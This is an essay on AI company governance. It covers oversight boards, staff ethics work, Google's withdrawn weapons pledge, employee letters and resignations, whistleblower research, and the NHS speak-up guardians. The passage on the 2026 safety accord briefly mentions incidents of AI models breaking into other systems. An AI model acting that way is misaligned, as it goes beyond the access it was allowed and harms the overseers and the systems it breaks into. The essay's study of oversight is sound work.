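Meta's Oversight Board is better protected than any of these bodies, but it decides much smaller matters, mostly whether particular posts should stay up. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for it in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a member for breaching the board's code of conduct, but not for how the member decides a case.

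Meta has agreed to carry out its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law. In May 2021, for example, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company could not leave it indefinite. Facebook then set a term of two years. The board can only make recommendations on general policy, although Meta must respond to them.

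The Oversight Board also publishes its reasons, including when it thinks Meta has misled it. In October 2021 it reported that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review. The board learned this partly from press reports based on a whistleblower's documents, so even a body with secure funding and binding powers relied in part on an employee willing to speak up.

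In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The Oversight Board had no power to prevent this. That April it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights. The board has continued to take cases, and in early 2026 it took up its first about Meta permanently disabling an account. The board still needs Meta to add money to its trust from time to time, so Meta could let the board's funding run out without formally abolishing it.

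Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore a post, but it has no say over when Meta releases an AI model. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, so its compliance with those orders is weak evidence of how it would respond to an order to hold back a model it had spent billions of dollars to build.

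## Interviews, open letters and resignations: what staff goodwill achieves

Employees sometimes protect a commitment when no board or committee will. They have started safety work in their own time, pressured Google into giving up a military contract and drawn worldwide attention to AI risks by resigning. Some companies created formal teams only after volunteers had shown the work was needed. But employees rarely control what they win, and management can usually reverse it once those employees have left or lost their leverage.

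### Volunteers who did the work first

Two sets of interviews show staff goodwill in everyday work. Both concern "responsible AI" or "AI ethics", the effort to prevent harms such as biased decisions by AI systems. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. The interviewees' jobs ranged from engineering to law, and 21 of them lived in the United States. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 did it without a team.

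In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was heading for release. One interviewee took screenshots of troubling results and sent them to influential colleagues to build support. No office could have assigned this work, because the companies had not yet accepted that it was anyone's job. This is probably the best argument for goodwill, since someone has to believe a permanent body is needed before a company will create one.

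The volunteers took on this work without pay and sometimes put their careers at risk. Many had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Several interviewees thought their own seniority made colleagues listen to their concerns, which suggests that a junior employee with the same concerns might have been ignored. By October 2020 some of the 26 had left their organisations, though Rakova and colleagues don't say why.

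Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks and conferences on the subject. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, so the study may have missed some of the people with the most to tell.

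The interviewees usually found product teams friendly, but had little authority to change a product, so they had to win support one team at a time. One, whom the researchers call Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics". She told teams instead that she could help them make a better product, much as American diversity specialists had done in the 1980s. Another, Dave, tried to find out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results.

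Relying on goodwill worked best with teams that already cared about ethics. Ethics staff sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed, so the products that most needed review may have been the least likely to get it. A mandatory review would at least have covered both kinds of team.

Frequent reorganisations made the problem worse. An intern called James had three different bosses in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. When ethics work depends on personal relationships, a reorganisation can undo it without anyone intending to. Those relationships may not have reached many product managers anyway. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company, though this is a tiny sample.

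Interviewees in both studies wanted support from senior leaders and a role early in a product's design, before a launch date made changes expensive. A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with a more formal process, in which an impact assessment at the start of a project could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval. They mostly liked this process. Rakova and colleagues warn that formal processes can also backfire, because rigid incentives sometimes discouraged people from dealing with problems they had already found.

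Both studies are dated and mainly concern fairness in ordinary products. Rakova and colleagues finished their interviews years before any company published a safety framework. Both studies also relied on people who wanted their employers to do more, and such people may blame the organisation for arguments they lost on the merits. A director told Ali and colleagues that his company reviewed its launches properly and that he had never needed its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias.

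A broader study from 2023, *It's about Power* by David Gray Widder and colleagues, drew on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews with software engineers. It found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, partly because they could not risk losing their jobs. Staff who test today's most capable models may be in a stronger position, since their skills are scarce and their companies have published rules they can cite. No comparable study of these staff appears to exist.

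### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google's promise not to build AI weapons began with a staff protest and lasted almost seven years. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a clear policy against building warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

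Within three months the staff had most of what they wanted. On 1 June Google told them that it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June Pichai published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. No law or oversight board had required Google to take either step.

The promise seems to have influenced at least one much larger decision. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may have been only part of the reason.

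Google probably kept the promise for several reasons. It was competing for researchers who could easily find other jobs, and its managers had just seen how many of them would object. It also created a team to review products against the principles, so enforcement no longer depended on the protesters alone. Keeping the promise also meant giving up fairly little business, because Pichai had said from the start that Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity. In 2022 the company won a share of another Pentagon cloud programme, worth up to $9 billion, without changing its principles.

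Most of these supports weakened before the text changed. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in early 2023, which made it riskier for the remaining staff to resign in protest. In January 2024 Wired reported that Google had broken up the review team after its founder left the role, and had moved most of its members to another division. That April Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted its offices. The same year, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts, but it did not end them.

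Google removed the weapons pledge on 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Google executive James Manyika cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer lists uses of AI that it will refuse.

The 2018 protesters had won a written pledge and, indirectly, a team to apply it, but no rule requiring anyone outside management to agree before Google changed the pledge. An independent board might have accepted the argument about democracies too, but Google would have had to make it before dropping the pledge instead of on the same day.

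Staff asked for less in 2026 than in 2018, when Google's employees asked the company to stay out of warfare altogether. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes a 2026 letter in which nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on their AI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

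### *Pacing the Frontier*

Employees of rival AI companies can act together in ways that their employers can't easily copy, such as by signing the same letter. The companies worry that they could face antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

More than 1,000 AI company staff signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing development. The number of signatures later rose above 1,300.

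The letter's modest request helps to explain how many people signed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that signatories only had to think the world should have the option to slow AI development, even if they didn't want to slow down now or disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

The signatories also included some of the companies' leaders, such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Their signatures gave the letter more authority but made the two companies' endorsements of it less independent. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

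It is hard to tell how much the letter changed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, partly credits it for pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman attributed OpenAI's pause to the Hugging Face attack, so that pause might well have happened without the letter. On 28 August, exactly a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

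The US government's most visible response came on 29 September, when President Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

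The accord promises standing bodies inside each company. None of its four layers is the tool for slowing development across the industry that the letter's signatories had requested. The accord's wording on models that break into other systems follows a series of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The letter may have made such an agreement easier to reach, but those incidents alone gave the government a reason to act.

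John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed the letter, wrote that it helps to establish "common knowledge", which is probably its main value. An engineer who privately worries about the pace of AI research may not know how many colleagues agree, or whether they would say so. After the letter, everyone knew that more than 1,000 people were willing to express that concern publicly. Anyone who objects later will be less isolated, but the letter gives nobody the power to stop a training run.

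### What a resignation gains and loses

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, delays exit and so gives voice more time to work. The threat of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave.

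But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. In one of Hirschman's examples, the Nigerian railway's most demanding customers switched to lorries when its service declined. The railway could count on public money to cover the lost revenue, so their departure put little pressure on it, and it no longer had to listen to their complaints.

AI companies can lose their most demanding employees in the same way. The table shows four well-known departures.

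| Who left | When | Work | What followed in public | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Co-led Superalignment | Reporting on the team's missing computing power | A leader, and then the whole team |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Led AGI Readiness | A warning that no leading AI company was ready for AGI | The adviser and the team |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Researched how to train models | Worldwide news coverage and new calls for a slowdown | A critic outside the safety teams |
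| David Robinson, OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | Led the writing of safety reports | An essay in The Atlantic and a reply from OpenAI | An author of its safety framework |

When Leike resigned, he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His explanation helped make an internal dispute over computing power public, but too late to save his team. By that August, Fortune had named eight more researchers who had left, including Schulman.

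Coxon's resignation had the quickest effect. He had spent three years on training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Within a week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis soon supported Amodei's call. Members of Congress from both parties demanded investigations.

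Coxon's colleagues helped him achieve this. His departure made it easier for them to speak, and two who kept their jobs at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed parts of his account. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Their support made Coxon's departure more credible, because it is harder for a company to dismiss a former employee as disgruntled when the head of its alignment research agrees with him.

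Robinson's departure shows more clearly what a company loses when safety staff resign. He had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He left while OpenAI was rewriting that framework, so the people finishing the new version will have one fewer colleague who remembers the reasoning behind the old one. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

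Each resignation may also attract less attention than the one before. Robinson himself called leaving OpenAI "something of a cliché", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

Resignations can make a company less likely to delay rushed launches, even when they succeed as publicity. Suppose managers will delay a launch only if at least three of ten reviewers object, and four of the ten would object to a rushed one. Two of the four resign in protest, and the company replaces them with people who are comfortable with its pace. The next rushed launch will draw only two objections, so under the same rule managers will not delay it. The resignations might still be worthwhile if they persuade a government to act.

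### Leave or stay?

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded researchers to leave the leading AI companies. His *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) argues that safety work inside these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that the companies mainly want the next model to be easier to ship. If so, safety researchers may be speeding up the releases they worry about. Bengio thinks none of the companies is prepared to build advanced AI safely, so he also rejects the argument that each must win because its rivals would be less responsible.

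Bengio has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing safer AI and wants to hire such people. He also grants that there are real reasons to stay, since employees know much more about the models than the public does and have far greater resources to study them. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September, urging people who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. The coalition aims to help them work together to hold companies to their safety commitments.

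Hirschman's work offers arguments for both staying and leaving. He noted that some exits are never complete, because people who leave still have to live with what the organisation produces. A researcher who quits Anthropic is no safer from its models than before, and so has reason to consider whether leaving will improve or worsen the company's conduct. But Hirschman also observed that officials who stay to oppose a bad policy tend to overestimate their influence. Their colleagues come to expect the objection, hear it politely and carry on. Staff can also stay loyal without voicing much objection. Coxon told Time that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down.

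Whether it is better to stay or resign probably depends on what a person can still do. Someone who can stop a training run, or who reports directly to an independent board committee, gives up much more by leaving than someone whose test results have no effect on launches. Staying also carries risks, as OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 showed.

A joint threat to leave is far more powerful than a series of separate resignations. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used one to bring Sam Altman back as chief executive, without having to leave. Safety staff could in principle do the same, for example by agreeing to resign together if their company dropped a particular commitment. However, they would be a smaller group and might not all have job offers elsewhere, as OpenAI's staff did from Microsoft.

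Some people leave to keep working on the same problem from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join the evaluation group METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. According to Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, he wants companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders check that they meet minimum standards. His move took a safety researcher from Anthropic but gave METR, whose job is to examine such companies, someone who knows how they work. It will do the most good if the companies are required to give METR access.

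### Are structures only as good as the people in them?

Defenders of goodwill can reply that a committee of indifferent people will approve anything. HBOS had a risk function, but its successive directors hoped for better jobs elsewhere in the bank. Ali and colleagues note that even privacy and security, which interviewees admired for their formal checks, depend on individual champions inside software teams.

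The objection is correct about committees, but a formal structure greatly changes what the same person can do. Dave had no formal process to rely on, so he had to find the right allies on every team. If review were mandatory, an equally committed person could spend that time examining products, including those from teams that would never have invited Dave. The job would also take less courage, because it is easier to write "not ready" on a required review form than to interrupt a launch that nobody asked you to judge.

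A veto makes an even bigger difference. At a workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings, several groups of participants recommended that people at many levels, from individual staff to board members, be able to stop an AI system. The groups thought it most important that nobody could overrule the decision. The participants were self-selected and had a strong interest in responsible AI. A company that gave every employee a veto might never release anything, so a committee with a veto and a few committed members is more realistic.

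Structures also affect who stays. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, but left because he expected that he would one day find a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle with no protection.

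## Research on whistleblowing and retaliation

Dave's fear of having to blow the whistle without protection was reasonable. Employees have exposed more large American frauds than any other group, but they have usually suffered badly for it and have seldom won rulings under a law meant to protect them. Financial rewards and reporting channels that staff actually use have a better record, though the evidence comes from company fraud and hospitals, not AI.

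Studies of whistleblowing measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether staff report more problems, whether managers retaliate less, and whether the company keeps its commitments. Suppose a company opens a hotline, and the number of staff who report problems rises from 10 to 50 a year while the share of them whom managers punish falls from 20% to 10%. Each reporter is safer, but managers now punish five people a year instead of two, and the company may not have fixed any of the reported problems.

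### Who exposed corporate fraud, and what it cost them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first revealed each reported fraud at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case. This left 216 alleged frauds, which companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 152 of them, someone other than the company's management or board first revealed the alleged fraud.

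Employees exposed 17% of these 152 frauds, while journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which have a legal duty to look for such problems, together exposed about 17%. Dyck and colleagues think employees do well because they come across the evidence in their normal work, while an outsider has to search for it. An engineer who notices that a safety test never ran presumably has the same advantage.

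These figures probably understate what formal oversight achieves, because a board that stops a fraud early leaves no lawsuit for researchers to find.

Only 27 of the cases involved employees, and the article gives two figures for the share who concealed their identity, 45% and 37%. The 37% figure is consistent with the article's other percentages and implies that 17 employees gave their names. Fourteen of them said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many also said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town. Five of the 17 sued for wrongful dismissal, but it is unclear whether their employers fired them for raising the problem internally or whether some went public in revenge for losing their jobs.

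Seventeen people is a very small group, and all of them had decided that speaking up was worth the risk. Colleagues who kept quiet may have expected worse consequences.

An official role did not protect auditors either. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of those whose clients' frauds came to light some other way.

### Paying people to report

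The US False Claims Act lets someone who reports fraud against the government collect 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Three rewards in the sample were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, although the employees waited five to ten years for them.

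Dyck and colleagues tested whether healthcare staff were more willing to report because their industry is heavily regulated, or saw more wrongdoing because their companies have fewer layers of management. Neither explained the difference between healthcare and other industries. Frivolous lawsuits were also less common in healthcare, which counts against the worry that rewards encourage false claims. But healthcare is only one industry, and it may differ from the others in some way the researchers did not measure.

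This kind of reward would be harder to design for AI safety because it has to be paid out of a large sum of recovered money. Even 30% of California's $1 million maximum fine for breaking a safety framework would be $300,000, well below the top salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness.

### Did legal protection bring more employees forward?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The law bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud. It also requires the board's audit committee to set up a confidential, anonymous way to report accounting concerns. Management used to choose the company's auditors, but the law gave the power to hire and fire them to the audit committee, which must be made up of independent directors.

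The share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%, while the share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%. An earlier version of the study by Dyck and colleagues found that people with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered 35% of cases before the law and slightly more than half afterwards.

Even if changing the auditors' position worked, the fall in the employees' share doesn't show that protecting individuals failed, because that share would also fall if auditors exposed more frauds and employees exposed as many as before. Suppose employees exposed 18 frauds both before and after the law, while auditors went from 6 to 30 and everyone else stayed at 76. The employees' share would fall from 18% to about 15% and the auditors' would rise from 6% to about 24%, close to the real figures.

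The auditors' improvement is more striking, but it also has several possible causes. A new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had just shown them what they could lose. Dyck and colleagues could not separate these effects from the effect of changing who hires auditors.

Job protection might do little for whistleblowers. It does not stop colleagues from shunning them or managers from passing them over for promotion, and it is no help if exposing fraud bankrupts the company.

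### Reporting systems that staff use

Because American public companies must have an internal reporting system, it is more useful to compare systems that staff use with systems they rarely use. Stubben and Welch (2020) did this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, using nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 public companies. The data came from NAVEX, the largest seller of these systems, which stands to benefit from favourable findings.

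Companies with more internal reports later had fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and for smaller sums. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study, compares companies whose use of the reporting system differed by one standard deviation, a conventional measure of how much companies differ. The company with higher use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less.

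A rise in reports may mean that managers are hearing about problems early enough to fix them. But the study can't rule out that well-run companies both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Companies whose managers were better protected from shareholders also tended to use their reporting systems less.

Congress required these systems to handle complaints about accounting, but only 0.7% of reports concerned accounting. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8% concerned workplace safety. An AI company could similarly cite heavy use of its hotline even if nobody had ever used it to report a skipped model test.

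NAVEX's more recent *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees and 2.37 million reports, or roughly three per 100 employees. The data come from customers' records, not a survey of staff, so like NAVEX's earlier figures, they can't show how many people saw wrongdoing but stayed silent.

### How often complainants win

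An employee who alleges retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley first complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly examined every decision from the law's first three years, more than 700. OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of 361 cases, or 3.6%. Employees who went on to the department's judges won 6 of 93 cases. By 2007 the review board above those judges had overturned three of the six wins and had never itself ruled for a whistleblower, according to Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation*.

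Supporters had called the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections some of the strongest in the world. Moberly found that most employees lost before anyone considered whether their employer had retaliated. OSHA rejected two-thirds of cases, and administrative law judges 95%, because the employee had broken a procedural rule or fell outside the law's definitions. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline for complaining. Others worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, or had reported fraud in general instead of fraud against shareholders. When the judges did consider whether retaliation had occurred, employees won slightly more than half the time.

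In 2010, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and made clear that the law covers subsidiaries. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported that by June of that year, the Department of Labor had upheld 25 complaints and rejected 1,066.

Rulings don't account for every outcome, because many complaints end in a settlement. The table uses OSHA figures, and its last row covers all the whistleblower laws OSHA enforces, including those on workplace safety and trucking.

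| Complaints | Total | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, fiscal year 2007 | 246 | 0 | 43 (17%) | 172 (70%) | 31 (13%) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, fiscal year 2008 | 196 | 0 | 42 (21%) | 130 (66%) | 24 (12%) |
| All laws, fiscal years 2008–2018 | 30,485 | 559 (2%) | 7,128 (23%) | 16,409 (54%) | 6,389 (21%) |

About a quarter of complainants therefore got something, well above 2%. The official figures may be slightly too high. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program*, an audit for Congress, found that errors in recording settlements had probably raised the reported 2007 success rate from 19% to 21%. A settlement also doesn't necessarily restore someone's job, as Paul Moore found at HBOS.

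None of these figures measures how common retaliation is, because some complaints have no merit and many people who suffer retaliation never complain. OSHA reports completing 163 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in 2018 and 114 in 2023. The drop could mean that employers retaliate less or that employees expect less from complaining.

An individual right also needs a public office with enough staff to enforce it. Whistleblower complaints to OSHA rose from 7,408 in 2014 to 9,566 in 2018, while the number of investigators fell from 100 to 76, according to the law firm Ogletree. Complaints per investigator therefore rose from 74 to 126. Employees had to wait longer to use their rights, even though Congress had not weakened those rights in that period.

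### Do these laws deter misconduct?

Deterrence is harder to study, because a fraud that nobody commits leaves no record. Dyck and colleagues say they cannot answer the question with their data. Later research offers some evidence of deterrence. Jaron Wilde found in 2017 that companies were less likely to misreport their finances after an employee's whistleblowing complaint than similar companies without one. In 2022 Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which pays people who report securities violations to the SEC. They estimated that accounting fraud became less likely at companies newly covered by such a law, relative to companies already covered by similar state laws.

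The main evidence on the other side comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Moberly (2012), in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*, points out that employees warned about problems in the subprime mortgage industry, but executives, regulators and law enforcement agencies ignored the warnings. Reports can deter managers only if those managers expect someone to act on the reports. If an AI company's staff can report a broken safety commitment but no authority has the power or expertise to respond, the company's leaders have little to fear from such reports.

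### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

England's National Health Service (NHS) gave staff a person to turn to with concerns, as well as legal protection. Sir Robert Francis led the inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust where patients suffered appalling care and managers failed to act on warnings. His second review, published in 2015, examined how the NHS treats staff who raise concerns. It led to the creation of Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in individual organisations and a National Guardian's Office to train and support them.

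The NHS's standard contract requires organisations to have a Freedom to Speak Up guardian. The guardian hears concerns in confidence, passes them to people who can act and presses for a response, but can't order the organisation to fix anything. If a guardian leaves, the organisation must appoint another, so staff do not depend on finding a sympathetic manager.

Staff brought 7,087 cases to the guardians in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). The number rose partly because the network grew from 200 guardians to more than 1,500 and spread to hospices, family doctors and private providers. As with company hotlines, only a minority of cases were about the danger that had prompted the scheme. In the six months to September 2025, 17% involved patient safety or quality, and 42% involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour.

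Retaliation, which the NHS calls detriment, appears in 2.6% of cases in the same records. This figure isn't comparable with the 14 of 17 fraud whistleblowers, because most guardian cases are much less threatening to an employer than an accusation of fraud. Retaliation may also come months after a guardian records a case, and people who expect it may never approach a guardian. Among 5,304 workers who gave feedback, 74% said they would speak up again, but those who had a bad experience may have been either less or more likely than others to reply.

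A wider annual survey of NHS staff, most of whom have never taken a concern to a guardian, shows less favourable results. The survey is commissioned by NHS England, which runs the health service. In 2025, 71% of respondents felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organisation would address them. The survey's overall score for speaking up fell to its lowest in five years, even though guardians were handling about five times as many cases as in 2017/18.

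Guardians themselves were happier, according to the National Guardian's Office's survey report *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (2025), but the office was asking people it had trained about their own job. Even so, 37% of the 184 support calls the office took in 2025/26 came from guardians seeking support in their role, often because leaders gave them too little backing or protected time.

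The table shows which of the three results each source measured.

| Source | More reports | Less retaliation | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Employees' share of exposed frauds | The experience of 17 named employees | Not measured |
| Stubben and Welch | Number of internal reports | Not measured | Indirectly, through lawsuits and fines |
| Moberly and OSHA | Not measured | Outcomes of complaints, not how often retaliation occurs | Not measured |
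| Guardians' records | Number of cases | Share of cases that mention it | Not measured |
| NHS staff survey | Whether staff feel safe to report | Indirectly, through that feeling of safety | Whether staff expect action |

The last column matters most for AI safety commitments but has the weakest evidence. A direct test would check whether organisations with a well-supported guardian kept more of their specific promises, such as minimum staffing on a ward, after their leaders changed.

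### Closing the national office

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended dissolving the National Guardian's Office. Its reasoning, as quoted by the charity Patient Safety Learning, began "Now that guardians have been established across providers". In other words, the office was no longer needed because it had built the network. An AI company could use the same argument to close a central safety team once every product group had its own safety lead.

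Jayne Chidgey-Clark, the National Guardian, retired that summer, and the National Guardian's Office confirmed in *Dr Jayne Chidgey Clark retires from her role as National Guardian* (2025) that nobody would replace her. An interim director ran the office until it closed on 30 June 2026, three months later than first planned.

Much of its work continues elsewhere. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out who took over what:

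| Task | Before the closure | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | National Guardian's Office | NHS England hosts it, and employers must ensure guardians complete it |
| Yearly refresher training | Compulsory | Optional, if it continues |
| Confidential advice for guardians | National Guardian's Office | NHS England |
| Public register of guardians | National Guardian's Office | Closed, with each employer listing its own |
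| Case data | Collected from all guardians | Collected from NHS trusts and local commissioning boards, paused for others |
| Reviews of where speaking up fails | National Guardian's Office | Ended |

The employers that guardians may need to challenge have gained the most responsibility. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, is supposed to check the arrangements in NHS trusts. Some people consulted on the plan worried that guardians would hesitate to seek advice from NHS England, because it also oversees their employers. NHS England promised to keep the advice separate from its regulatory work. Critics predicted a "chilling effect" on staff, according to a Health Service Journal article summarised by Patient Safety Learning (2026). However, many people in the consultation felt that the old office's reviews had not achieved what they were meant to.

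It is too early to know whether closing the national office has made speaking up riskier. McCarthy (2026), in *Staff tell Putney hospital bosses that speaking up brings repercussions*, reported that staff at a London hospital group told its board in October that colleagues had suffered for raising concerns, but similar complaints were common before the office closed. The pause in data collection will make any change outside NHS trusts harder to detect.

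Protections for individual staff can also disappear with the body that provides them. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body guarantees anonymity to NHS staff who report unsafe care. In *Andy Burnham risks another Mid Staffs scandal*, Morgan warned in August 2026 that the government's plan to merge the body into the Care Quality Commission would remove that guarantee. Morgan is an opposition MP who was campaigning against the bill.

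Political support can still prevent a public body from being abolished. The government had also planned to abolish Healthwatch England, which represents patients. The health secretary, Yvette Cooper, dropped the plan in October 2026 after MPs from across the political spectrum objected, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry* (2026). The National Guardian's Office had closed almost four months earlier.

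Its work may have to move again, because the government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish NHS England itself and absorb it into the health department. The NHS standard contract for 2026/27 still requires local guardians, but the contract comes up for revision every year.

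## Legal protection for AI company staff, and the first tests of it

Since 2024, employees of AI companies have gained more legal protection for reporting dangers, mainly in California and the EU. The protection covers reports to public authorities and usually reports to people inside the company, but rarely information shared with outside safety groups. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 in a dispute partly about such sharing, so they may have had little legal protection.

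### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

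The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would release them from the promise and let them keep their vested equity. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity. In August he confirmed that OpenAI had removed the clauses on equity and on silence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

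Publicity seems to have caused the change. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage, at a time when the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. No board or committee is publicly known to have objected to the terms before then. Staff goodwill achieved the change, but few employees would risk $2 million on principle. OpenAI also kept control of its future contracts, so the people it hired later had only its promise that the clauses would not return.

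In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements could illegally penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked the company for its past and current agreements, but had not received them by early August, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

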